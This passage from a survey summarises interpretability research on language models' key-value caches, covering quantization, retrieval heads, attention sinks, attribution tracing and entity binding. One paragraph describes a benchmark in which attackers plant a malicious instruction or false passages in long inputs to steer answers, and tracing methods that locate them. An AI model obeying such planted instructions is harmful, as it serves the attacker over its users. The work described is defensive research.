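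Gupta and Li tested this on pairs of models in which a small model proposes tokens and a larger one accepts or rejects them. They compressed only the small model's cache and counted accepted tokens. With one scale per token, 8-bit keys and 4-bit values did 10.87 percentage points better than 4-bit keys and 8-bit values. With one scale per key component, they did 0.25 points worse. A test that changed only the key rounding, on one pair of Qwen models, gave a similar result (28.70 points better and 0.33 points worse, respectively).

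But giving keys more bits than values still helped when bits were scarcer. In a test of finding a passkey in a long text, 4-bit keys with 2-bit values beat the reverse by 81.25 points under the simple rounding and by 16.15 under the better one. *RateQuant* (2026) finds that the best division is 2.85 bits for keys and 2.15 for values at an average of 2.5 bits, but nearly even (4.1 and 3.9) at an average of 4. *MiSTiQ* (2026), which uses another form of quantization, also reports that favouring keys can improve accuracy. Much of the apparent gap between keys and values thus comes from poor rounding, but a smaller gap remains at very low precision.

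Keys can need fewer directions than values while needing more precision in each. *OVAL* (2026) represents keys with 8 directions and values with 16 in its tests on long reasoning. *VFold* (2026) finds that models tolerate averaging values across layers far better than averaging keys, and suggests that the softmax amplifies errors in keys. Sensitivity to key errors also differs between heads. In one model that applies the same layers repeatedly, *Where KV-Cache Error Lives in Looped Language Models* (2026) traces 96% of the degradation from using 2-bit keys in the first layer's first pass to a single head.

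If values and keys describe the same token, storing both may be partly redundant. On this basis, *Grouped Value Attention* (2026) proposes a model that caches only values for content and computes the matching keys from them with a learned linear map.

### Why decodable information may go unused

A sufficiently powerful probe can recover almost anything from the cache. *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes how someone with the cache and the model's weights can invert the first layer's key or value matrix, recover each token's embedding and look up the token. This works only when heads do not share keys and values. Someone who has recovered the whole text can draw conclusions from it that the model never drew, and a powerful probe could do the same, which is one reason to prefer simple probes.

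Even a simple probe can find information that has no effect. Suppose that every key in a text contains the same added vector *m*. The score for entry *j* becomes

$$q \cdot (k_j + m) = q \cdot k_j + q \cdot m$$

Adding the same vector *m* to every cached key in a head shifts all of a query's attention scores by the same amount, and the softmax cancels the shift. *HeadQ* (2026) discusses such a shared component in cached keys. If *m* differed between French and English texts, a probe on the keys could identify the language, even though *m* would not change where the head attends.

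Compression experiments also show that how much a direction varies is an unreliable guide to how much the model depends on it. Laus and colleagues compared their method with a simpler version that gives bits to the directions that vary most, ignoring how much queries and the output matrix use them. At 2 bits, the full method stayed close to the original accuracy on long texts, while the simpler version got much worse as the texts got longer.

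Probe scores can also fail to match a model's behaviour. In *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026) removed growing shares of the cache in five models and probed the hidden states for the type of the correct answer, such as a person or a place. Moderate removal lowered some probe scores while the models still answered correctly. Near 90% removal, the models invented answers much more often, although some answer types remained easy to decode. The probe's task was easier than the model's because it required only the type of answer, not the answer itself.

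In *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether a model uses the content that can be decoded from its cache. They divided images into 16 regions and trained a decoder to reconstruct the pixels from the cached keys and values of two vision-language models. To measure how much each region's entries held, they took the decoder's score on the original entries and subtracted its score after shuffling the entries within the image. They then blocked attention to one region at a time and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer fell.

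Across 72 held-out images, the correlation between decodability and this effect was −0.01 for Gemma-4-12B and −0.05 for InternVL3.5-8B, and neither differed reliably from zero. An insensitive test could produce the same result, but this one detected a correlation between the attention a region received and its effect, at 0.11 and 0.12. The hypothesis was fixed in advance, and the analysis adjusted for texture, position and attention.

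Removing one region at a time can miss information that several regions share. Removing the whole image lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 8.1 and 9.9 on average, far more than removing single regions did. The experiment shows that decodability does not predict which individual regions matter, but the models may still use some of the decodable content.

A more specific control replaces the information and leaves everything else in place. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) did this for a head that attends to the matching opening bracket in strings of nested brackets. The experiment replaced that bracket's key with the key of a different type of bracket at the same position in another string, so the rotation stayed the same and only the content changed. Average attention to the bracket fell from 0.183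 to 0.063 across 6,212 swaps, so the content of the key affects which entry this head reads.

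## How does a later token find and read an earlier entry?

Swapping the opening bracket's key changed where the head attended but not what it could carry over, because a head uses separate weights for attending and for carrying information over.

### Matching and carrying

Let *h* be the rescaled residual stream entering a layer. Leaving out the rotation for position, the score that token *i* gives to entry *j*, and the update that entry *j* then contributes at *i*, are

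$$s_{ij} = \frac{h_i\,(W_Q W_K^{\top})\,h_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \Delta_{ij} = a_{ij}\;h_j\,(W_V W_O)$$

A head uses its query and key matrices to compute the weight *a*ᵢⱼ that a later token gives an earlier entry, and its value and output matrices to compute the information it carries from that entry. The later token's vector, *h*ᵢ, affects the update only through *a*ᵢⱼ. The head therefore carries the same information from an entry to every later token, and the query changes only how strongly that information is weighted. Any other information from the same entry has to reach the later token through another head.

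Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, built a small task that requires both finding an entry and reading it. They gave a single attention head 16 vectors, each containing two random codes and a class label. They also gave it a query vector containing the codes of one of those vectors but not its label. In most settings, the trained head output the matching vector's label 99% of the time. When they swapped the code components of two vectors' keys, all the attention moved from one vector to the other.

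### Induction heads

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. Olsson and colleagues described such heads in 2022. Suppose the text so far is "blue lamp near blue". An induction head makes "lamp" more likely as the next token, with help from another head in a lower layer:

1. At "lamp", the lower head attends to the token just before it and adds the information "the previous token was *blue*" to the residual stream.
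2. In a higher layer, the induction head computes the key for "lamp" from this residual stream, so the key records that the token follows "blue". The value records the token itself. Both go into the cache.
3. At the second "blue", the induction head computes a query that matches the keys of tokens that follow "blue". If it scores 6 against the key for "lamp" and 0 against the other three entries, "lamp" gets *e*⁶/(*e*⁶ + 3), or 99%, of the weight.
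4. The output matrix turns the value into an update that raises the probability of "lamp".

A single layer could not do this, because the key for "lamp" would depend only on that word and its position. The example also shows that a later token can find an entry using one piece of information (the word before it) and read another from it (the word itself).

### Retrieval heads

Finding an entry is harder in a long text because all entries share a fixed total weight. If 100,000 other entries each had a score of 0, a score of 6 would give "lamp" only 0.4% of the weight. The entry would need a score of about 11.5 to get half.

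Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that do this in four families of models. They hid a sentence, the "needle", in a long unrelated text and asked a question that the model could answer only by copying from it. A head counted as copying a token if the entry it attended to most was in the needle and held the token the model was generating. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle's tokens that it copied, so a head that copies 9 tokens of a 10-token needle scores 0.9. They averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, with three needles, 20 text lengths up to 50,000 tokens and 10 needle positions.

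Only 3–6% of heads scored above 0.1, the threshold for a "retrieval head", and 45–73% scored exactly zero. Models made by further training a base model on longer texts or on conversations had nearly the same retrieval heads as the base model.

Wu and colleagues then switched off the 50 or so highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, and every model scored below 50 out of 100 on the needle test. Switching off random heads had a much smaller effect. In one test, the needle was a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads off, the model's answer included the sandwich but not the park. With all of them off, the answer was fluent but recommended the Golden Gate Bridge. Step-by-step reasoning also got worse, because the model missed details in the question, but direct answers from the model's own knowledge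 barely changed.

The retrieval score counts only word-for-word copying, so it can miss heads that read an entry to paraphrase or reason from it. *DuoAttention* (2024) instead measures how much the model's output changes when a head loses access to most of its cache, and finds important heads that attention scores do not reveal. QRHead, a 2025 method that *DySCO* (2026) builds on, ranks heads by how much attention they give to relevant passages in realistic tasks.

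*Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) confirmed that retrieval heads survive further training. Qwen3-VL-8B kept most of the text retrieval heads of the language model it was built from, even after training on images. But the heads that ranked highest varied with text length, especially for retrieving images.

In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) challenged the idea of a fixed set more directly by applying the copying test to each generated token separately. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied at each token, but 238 of the model's 1,024 heads copied at least once. The sets of heads that copied at consecutive tokens had an overlap of only 0.28, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either.

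Lin and colleagues also compared the active heads with the 100 that had the highest average scores and found an overlap of 0.124. The maximum possible overlap between 13 heads and 100 is 0.13, so the result implies that on average at least 12 of the 13 active heads were among those 100. The active set changes from token to token, but mostly within a pool of about a tenth of the model's heads. Lin and colleagues, however, take the overlap as evidence that the active heads do not come from a somewhat larger fixed pool.

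In a second experiment, Lin and colleagues ran the model twice for each token, first to find the active heads and then with those heads switched off. This damaged retrieval far more than switching off the same number of top-ranked or random heads. Other heads began to copy in their place, including 5 to 7 of the usual top 20, but accuracy still fell from 100% to 0% once 20 active heads were off. Part of the difference comes from the design, which selects exactly the heads that point to the token the model is about to produce, something no fixed list can do.

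### Why a query matches a key

Retrieval scores show which entry a head attends to, but not what made the query and key match. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method at Anthropic that breaks the score into parts. They first train sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a residual-stream vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Each direction, or feature, tends to be active on a recognizable kind of text, such as first names. If the features at the query position have directions *u*_f and strengths *x*_f, and those at the key position have directions *w*_g and strengths *y*_g, the score is

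$$s \propto \sum_{f}\sum_{g} x_f\,y_g\;\bigl(u_f\,W_Q W_K^{\top}\,w_g^{\top}\bigr) \;+\; \text{terms for bias and error}$$

Each term in the double sum is the contribution of one pair of features, so a researcher can sort the pairs by size to find the most important ones. The error terms cover whatever the dictionary does not reproduce.

Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". At the first "Sally", some heads attended to "Aunt" because "first name" features in the query matched "title before a name" features in the key. These heads carried over the information that the previous word was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally" because they favored names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

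To test the second reason, Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from the key for "Sally" in 3–10% of the model's heads, leaving the values unchanged. The model stopped predicting "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. So this induction mechanism uses a description of who Sally is, as well as matching the previous word. The researchers had to edit many heads because others compensated for the edited ones. When they froze the attention of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

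In another example, the model checks a fact by matching queries to keys. To answer whether a banana is yellow, it has some heads that attend from "yellow" to "banana" because the color is right, and others that attend from "red" to "banana" because the color is wrong. The information carried forward by the first group leads to "Yes", and that carried by the second leads to "No". Replacing the "yellow" features in the queries with "red" ones changed the answer to "No".

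Kamath and colleagues state several limits of the method. It explains the score of one entry, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of all the others, and finding out why a head gave those entries little weight still takes manual inspection. The features come from the residual stream, so they do not include the position information that rotary encoding adds later. Error terms sometimes make it unclear where a feature came from.

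Lee and colleagues avoid the dictionary. They choose a property in advance, compare how queries relate to keys that match it and keys that do not, and extract the directions that account for the difference. In Llama-3.1-8B, heads that pick out list items of a requested category used a single direction for each category, such as fruits or animals. Exchanging five such directions between two keys moved much of the attention from one item to the other, but not all of it, so the heads also use something the researchers had not looked for. (The same method finds directions that link an object to the box it is in, a case of binding.)

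### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention weight on an entry that has little to do with the current token. Xiao and colleagues described this in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the first token sometimes receives 20–50% of all attention, even when it only marks the start of the text. The usual explanation is that a head's weights must sum to one, so the weight has to go to some entry even when none is relevant.

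A head can do this harmlessly if the entry's value is small. As *One Token Is Enough* (2026) points out, the length of a head's output cannot exceed the weighted sum of the lengths of the values:

$$\lVert o_i\rVert \le \sum_j a_{ij}\,\lVert v_j\rVert$$

Suppose a head gives 90% of its weight to a sink whose value has length 0.1, and 10% to an entry whose value has length 5. The sink contributes 0.09 to the output and the other entry 0.5, more than five times as much. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) lists studies that found unusually small values at sinks in several kinds of model, including Llama and OLMo. When Wu and colleagues' models failed to find the needle and invented an answer, their retrieval heads also mostly attended to the first token.

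Causal masking helps explain why the first token acts as an attention sink. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) notes that every later token can attend to the first token, which can attend only to itself and so takes in no content from other tokens. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) tested this with texts that repeat one token. All the values are then identical, so mixing them changes nothing and the first position is no longer special. In all five models, no head gave the first token more than 30% of its attention. After one different token was inserted, 68–80% of heads exceeded that threshold in Llama-2-7B and 42–55% in Qwen2-7B, but almost none did in Pythia-1B. Position is not the whole explanation, because the start marker in Llama-3.2-3B still acted as a sink at position 16.

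Some researchers now doubt that sinks are empty. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that affects the output. In an ordinary causal model, the first token's entry cannot hold information about the rest of the text, because it is complete before the rest is processed, but a later sink could hold information about the text before it. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that attention within a passage concentrates on a few tokens, such as periods, and they suspect that these tokens gather the content of the sentence. A large weight on a period may therefore mean that the model is reading stored content, while the same weight on the start marker probably does not.

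### Tracing reads in long inputs

A complete record of which tokens attended to which grows with the square of the text's length. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Stream* that one head's attention weights take up 20 GB at 100,000 tokens. At that rate, the 272 heads of Gemma 3 4B would need about 5.4 TB, although the paper gives 3.84 TB.

Rosser and colleagues' method, Stream, groups tokens into blocks and repeatedly discards the less promising half of the candidates until each block of queries has only a few blocks of keys left. Its running time grows only slightly faster than the length of the text. It removed 97–99% of the links in reasoning texts and 90–96% in needle tests, and the path to the needle stayed visible. The criterion for success was lenient, since the model only had to reproduce two tokens in a row. The tests used models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters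 and texts of up to 20,000 tokens. Rosser and colleagues do not claim that the remaining links cause the output.

Other methods look for the passages responsible for an answer. Wang and colleagues compared ten of them on texts in which an attacker had planted false material. In the MuSiQue test, the attacker inserted the same malicious instruction five times into about 11,000 words. In the HotpotQA test, five of the passages retrieved for a question could be false ones written to produce a chosen answer. Each method named the five passages it considered most responsible. The table shows how many of those were in fact malicious, and the time per answer with Llama-3.1-8B:

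| Method | What it measures | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | Mean weight the answer gives to the passage | 77% (2.1 s) | 75% (0.8 s) |
| AT2 | The same, with some heads counting more | 87% (2.6 s) | 66% (1.5 s) |
| Passage alone | Probability of the answer given only that passage | 94% (4.2 s) | 77% (2.1 s) |
| Leave one out | Fall in probability without the passage | 17% (192 s) | 27% (27 s) |
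| TracLLM | Effects of many combinations of passages | 94% (404 s) | 80% (135 s) |
| AttnTrace | Attention, with two corrections | 99% (21.7 s) | 95% (8.1 s) |

Leaving one passage out fails when other copies still produce the answer. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) solves this by testing combinations of passages, which takes minutes. Plain attention is fast, but passages with the same message have similar keys and split the attention weight among them. AttnTrace averages the results from 30 random selections of 40% of the passages, so that fewer copies usually split the weight in each selection. It also counts only the five tokens in each passage that receive the most attention, so that unimportant words don't dilute the score.

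The passages that AttnTrace finds affect the output. In a test with three copies of the malicious instruction, deleting the five passages it identified reduced the attack's success rate from 77% to 1%. But AttnTrace was almost as accurate when it used Llama's attention weights to explain answers written by GPT-5. It can therefore identify influential text without showing which cache entries the original model read.

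Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaTrace*, trace a measured change in the output instead of relying on attention weights. They run the model on the original text and again with the chosen tokens masked, then divide the change in the answer's log-probability among those tokens. Within attention, masking can change both the weights *P* and the values *V*, and the method separates the two effects exactly:

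$$\Delta(PV) = \bar{P}\,\Delta V + \Delta P\,\bar{V}$$

The bars denote averages over the two runs. If an entry's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.6 and its value from 1 to 2, its contribution rises by 1.0, from 0.2 to 1.2. The change in value accounts for 0.4 of this increase (the average weight of 0.4 times the change of 1), and the change in weight accounts for 0.6 (the change of 0.4 times the average value of 1.5). The method carries these shares back through every layer to the input, where a token's total is positive if it supported the answer and negative if it opposed it.

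DeltaTrace needs two forward runs and one backward pass. Its extra memory grows in proportion to the text's length, but the computation for attention still grows with the square of that length. On needle tests with Qwen3-8B, it recovered 5.67 to 24.33 percentage points more of the relevant text than FlashTrace, an earlier method that follows importance back through a model's reasoning. Liang and colleagues also deleted tokens in order of their scores to see how quickly the answer became unlikely. DeltaTrace did best on 10 of 13 tasks, including the three that required several values of one key, but FlashTrace did better on the three with questions about several keys at once.

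Even an accurate trace can stop too early when the model has restated a fact along the way. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026), in *Tokengeist*, give the example of an airline assistant that promises a full refund from travel insurance. The assistant based this promise on its own earlier decision, which it reached by combining the customer's health problem with a field in the booking record. A single trace from the promise points most strongly to a message that confirms the cancellation but does not mention whether the insurance applies.

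When a trace reaches an earlier assistant message, Tang and colleagues start a new trace from that message, and they repeat this until they reach what the user or the system originally supplied. Across four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. Language models produced the reference answers, and people checked a sample. In one of the two sets of conversations, GPT-4.1 wrote the assistant's messages but a different model supplied the attention weights, so those traces show how the messages depend on one another, not what GPT-4.1 read from its cache.

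## How does the cache record which things belong together?

Finding an entry by its content is enough only when a single entry fits the question. Suppose a text says that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Two entries then hold countries, but only Thailand is relevant to the question "Which city does Bob live in?" The model cannot have learned the link between this Bob and Thailand during training, so it must get it from the cache. Researchers call this kind of link binding.

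### Binding IDs

In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this example in LLaMA-30B. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract label, called a binding ID, and stores it with both members. The entries for "Alice" and "France" then contain ID 0 as well as the words, and those for "Bob" and "Thailand" contain ID 1. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country with Bob's ID.

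They tested this idea by patching. They replaced the residual-stream vectors at one token in every layer with those from another text and froze the vectors at all other context tokens. This amounts to replacing one cache entry. For names, they also replaced the entry of the following token, which carried the binding too.

Suppose the other text begins "Carol lives in the capital city of Japan". The entry for "Japan" also has ID 0, so replacing the entry for "France" with it should move Alice to Tokyo and leave Bob in Bangkok. The model's answers followed this pattern. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced both the name and the country, the model linked the new name to the new country, and its predictions for the old name were roughly uniform. They call this property factorizability, meaning that each entry holds its own item and ID and can be replaced by another entry with the same ID.

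The model might instead pair words by their position in the text. To check, Feng and Steinhardt changed the rotary encoding so that the two names appeared to have traded places. The answers hardly changed, which they call position independence. Moving the countries had a small effect, because the model was more likely to choose whichever country seemed to come later, regardless of which person it belonged to. Their accuracy figures correct for this bias.

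They then asked what form the IDs take. The simplest possibility is that the model adds one vector for the item and another for the ID:

$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here Γ is the full vector for a name *e* or a country *a* in pair *k*, *f* is the part for the word and *b* is the part for the ID. Averaging the difference between second and first countries over 500 samples cancels the words and leaves *b*_A(1) − *b*_A(0). Adding this difference to the vectors for "France" and subtracting it from those for "Thailand" should swap their IDs, so that the model places Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. Swapping the names' IDs should do the same, and swapping both should restore the original pairs. The table gives the accuracy, judged by the original text:

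| | No change | Countries' IDs swapped | Names' IDs swapped | Both swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question about the first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Question about the second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| First person, random vectors | – | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Second person, random vectors | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near 0 means that the model consistently gave the other person's city. Guessing between the two cities would have given an accuracy of about 0.5. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so the result depends on the direction of the added vector.

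The model also worked with IDs that it had not produced itself. Combinations of known ID vectors worked when the two pairs' IDs were far enough apart, but accuracy fell to about chance when they were close together. IDs also transferred between tasks. In a text with three pairs, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the original IDs with ones measured elsewhere. Accuracy was 0.88 with IDs from the same task, 0.80 with IDs from sentences about who likes which food, and 0.71 with IDs from sentences about colored shapes. With random vectors it was 0.31, about the level of guessing.

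Models don't handle every task this way. In a multiple-choice test, Tulu-13B (a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions) had to remember which letter stood for "Positive" and which for "Negative". Feng and Steinhardt took two lists that differed only in which letter went with which word, and copied the vectors at the ends of the option words from one list to the other. The words and their order were the same, so their binding IDs should have been too, yet almost all the answers changed. The entries for the options apparently held the letters themselves, an arrangement Feng and Steinhardt call direct binding.

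### Lookbacks

Binding IDs explain what marks a pair, but not how the model gets from the question to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes a mechanism for this called a lookback. The model copies one piece of reference information to two tokens. The copy at the earlier token is called the address, and it sits beside the payload, which is the information to be retrieved. The copy at the later token is called the pointer. An attention head computes its query from the pointer and its key from the address, and when the two match, the value carries the payload to the later token.

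Their main experiments used Llama-3-70B and short stories in which characters may not know what others have done. For example, Bob fills an opaque jar with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. If neither sees the other, Carla believes that the cup contains coffee, while Bob doesn't know what is in it. Prakash and colleagues propose that the model labels each character, object and drink by its order of appearance. They call these labels ordering IDs, a term from a 2024 study by Dai and colleagues. To answer what Carla believes the cup contains, the model performs two lookbacks:

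1. The binding lookback finds the right drink. The entry for "coffee" has "second character, second object" as its address and "second drink" as its payload. The question about Carla and the cup supplies the matching pointer, so the model retrieves "second drink".
2. The answer lookback finds the word. "Second drink" now serves as the pointer and leads back to the same entry, where the payload is "coffee".

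To test the answer lookback, the researchers used another story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so the answer to the same question is "tea". They copied the residual-stream vector at the final token from this story into the original run, one layer at a time. From layer 56 on, the model answered "tea", because the vector already contained the word. Between layers 34 and 52 it answered "beer", which is the right answer in neither story, because the vector held only a pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story.

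In a related experiment, Prakash and colleagues replaced each drink's vector with the same drink's vector from a version of the story with the two sentences in reverse order. The words were identical, but the ordering IDs differed. Making this replacement in layers 33 to 38 changed the answer from "coffee" to "beer". So the vectors at a drink's token also record which character and object the drink goes with, and the keys and values of higher layers can pass this information on.

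Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", so Bob knows about the cup. Replacing this sentence's vectors in layers 10 to 23 changed the model's answer, as did replacing the vectors of the question and answer tokens after layer 31. Between these ranges, the answer changed only when both sets were replaced. A lookback explains this, since changing only the address or only the pointer leaves them unmatched. The payload seems to identify the character whom Bob observed, but experiments on stories with two characters could not confirm this. All the experiments used stories whose questions the model answered correctly, so they do not show what happens when it confuses two characters.

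Belief is one of several contexts in which a thing can have a value that differs from reality. In *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models texts such as "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." They trained a small set of directions that changed which color the model gave when copied from one run to another. Directions trained on one type of context also worked on others, including beliefs, past states and hypothetical situations. This suggests that models use a shared code for which context a question is about. But Steele and colleagues changed vectors at a later mention of the cup, in Qwen2.5-3B at layer 34 of 36, and they say the model re-reads the code from context when needed. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the entry for each color contains a tag for its context.

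### Positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms

The ordering IDs in the lookback experiments have only two values, first and second. With more pairs, the model must distinguish positions such as ninth and tenth. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) found that the model does this poorly and compensates in two other ways.

One of their examples uses four pairs. The original text is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Tim loves. The other text is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea", and the question is what Ann loves, so the answer is "pie". Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied the vector at the final token from the second run into the first, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. The new answer depends on what the vector refers to:

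| Mechanism | What the copied vector refers to | Answer in the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains "Ann" | ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" | pie |

If the vector had no effect, the answer would still be "tea".

The positional mechanism is consistent with Feng and Steinhardt's position independence. It relies on a record of order (for example, that a pair came second), and the cache entry keeps this record even if a researcher moves the entry to another position.

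The reflexive mechanism makes sense because of causal masking. Suppose the question is "Who loves pie?" The entry for "Pete" comes before "pie" and cannot record it, so the model cannot find "Pete" by looking for an entry that mentions pie. But the entry for "pie" can hold a pointer to "Pete". The model retrieves this pointer when it processes "pie" in the question, then follows it to "Pete".

Since "pie" was also the right answer to the second question, the copied vector might have contained the answer itself. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed that answer to "cod", a word absent from the original text. Copying the vector at the same layer no longer produced the second text's answer, as would be expected if the vector held a pointer to a word that the original text lacked. Copying it one layer later did make the model answer "cod", because by then the model had retrieved the word.

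With 20 groups of items, the positional mechanism almost fully determined the answer when it pointed to the first or last group. When it pointed to a group in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the other answers came from nearby groups, so the mechanism still gave an approximate position. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms each point to a single group. The model relied more on the lexical mechanism when the answer came last in its group, and more on the reflexive mechanism when the answer came first. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found this pattern in nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. They tested all nine models on two tasks and two of the models on ten tasks.

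To describe how the mechanisms combine, they fitted a formula that gives each group *i* a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\bigr) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}$$

The positional mechanism adds a bell curve centered on the group it indicates, *i*_P, with a width that can vary with position. The other two mechanisms each add a fixed amount to one group, *i*_L or *i*_R. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For Gemma-2-2B on a task about musicians, these matched the model's own probabilities with a score of 0.95, where 1 means identical. The paper's "95% agreement" refers to this score, which compares distributions averaged over 150 patched runs, so it does not mean that the formula predicts 95% of individual answers.

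Much of the improvement over earlier theories comes from allowing the positional mechanism to be imprecise. A purely positional account that puts all its probability on one group scored 0.44, lower than assuming that all groups are equally likely (0.50). When Gur-Arieh and colleagues kept the bell curve and removed the other two mechanisms, the average score was 0.76.

The cache supplies the information for all three mechanisms. In Gemma-2-2B, patching the words in the list showed that their vectors carry all three signals. The reflexive signal also depends on an additional step, in which the queried word in the question attends to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues blocked this attention, accuracy on questions that need the reflexive mechanism fell to 6%. When they blocked the queried word from attending to any item in the list, the model still scored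 90% on questions that can use the lexical mechanism.

Adding filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism and made the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may help explain why models often miss facts in the middle of long texts.

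### How binding develops during training

Experiments on finished models cannot show why models learn to bind in this way. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the correct next word is "tall". The actual items were arbitrary tokens in new pairs each time, so memorizing pairs did not help. To test for binding IDs, Li and Webb averaged the network's vectors at the final token over questions about each pair. When the network was asked about one pair, they subtracted that pair's average from its vector, added the other pair's average, and counted how often the answer switched to the other pair's attribute.

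The answer switched 23% of the time with a vocabulary of five tokens and nearly always with larger vocabularies. The rate fell from 100% to 44% when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, which lets a network rely on a token's identity instead of its role. A transformer and a plain MLP with no attention both reached 100%. Li and Webb conclude that such mechanisms emerge mainly because of varied training data, not the transformer's design.

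The evidence that variety matters is stronger than the evidence that both networks store bindings in the same way. The test changes the vector at the question, not the vectors of the pairs, and with two pairs it requires only a distinction between "first" and "second". The MLP has no keys, values or cache, and Li and Webb leave open how it implements the mechanism. Patching gave more specific evidence in the transformer, where two heads in the first layer carried the number of the pair, not the identity of a word. These networks have fewer than 100 million parameters and were trained on only one task, so models trained on ordinary text may develop binding differently.

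### Beyond simple templates

Most of the patching experiments use one-token names and attributes and put each group in its own clause. Even the filler text in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' tests contained no other people or objects for the model to track. Experiments with such simple texts don't show what happens when two facts share a word, when a text contains more facts than the model can keep apart, or when a fact changes.

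In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) investigated whether one token can hold information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters and trained probes on the residual stream at the end of each sentence. The probes could recover the traits of both the current character and the previous one, from largely unrelated directions. But the model used the copy of the previous character's traits only for some purposes. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", patching Bob's tokens could change the answer to "Who came after Alice?", and patching their keys had more effect than patching their values. Patching the same tokens had no effect when the model was asked who is tall, although a probe could read Alice's height from them.

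They then tested sentences in which two facts share an object: "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Qwen3-32B did barely better than guessing when asked who prepares or consumes what, and larger open models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. The newest models in the test, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, handled the shared objects most reliably, but Bogdan and Lindsey could not examine their internal vectors to find out how. The models had to answer immediately. With room to reason, a model could restate each fact separately, which would give each fact its own tokens.

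The number of pairs a model can keep track of is also limited. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, gave models a list of names, each paired with a one-word task, added distracting text and asked for one person's task. They defined capacity as the number of pairs at which recall falls halfway from its one-pair level to chance. Across 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, capacity grew with the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size raised its capacity by about 77%.

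In a second set of tests, which included larger models, capacity did not always increase with model size. It stayed between 3 and 6 pairs in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Qwen2.5 it rose from 3 pairs at 0.5 billion parameters to the test's limit of 24 at 3 billion, then fell to 16 at 7 billion. The measurements depend heavily on the procedure. OPT-1.3B, for example, had a capacity of 10 pairs in one set of tests and 38 in the other. The measurements are therefore more useful for comparing models within a test than for determining how many bindings a cache can hold.

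Changing facts are a particular problem for a cache, because the model cannot rewrite earlier entries. In *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, Oh and Demberg (2026) gave models texts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, followed by an instruction to swap the contents of R and S. They then asked the models what Box R contains.

They also tested whether binding IDs are present in keys, which patching the whole residual stream cannot show. They measured the average difference between the keys for two binding IDs in a small group of heads, did the same for queries, and added these differences during a run. The table shows how far the model's scores moved toward the object with the other ID:

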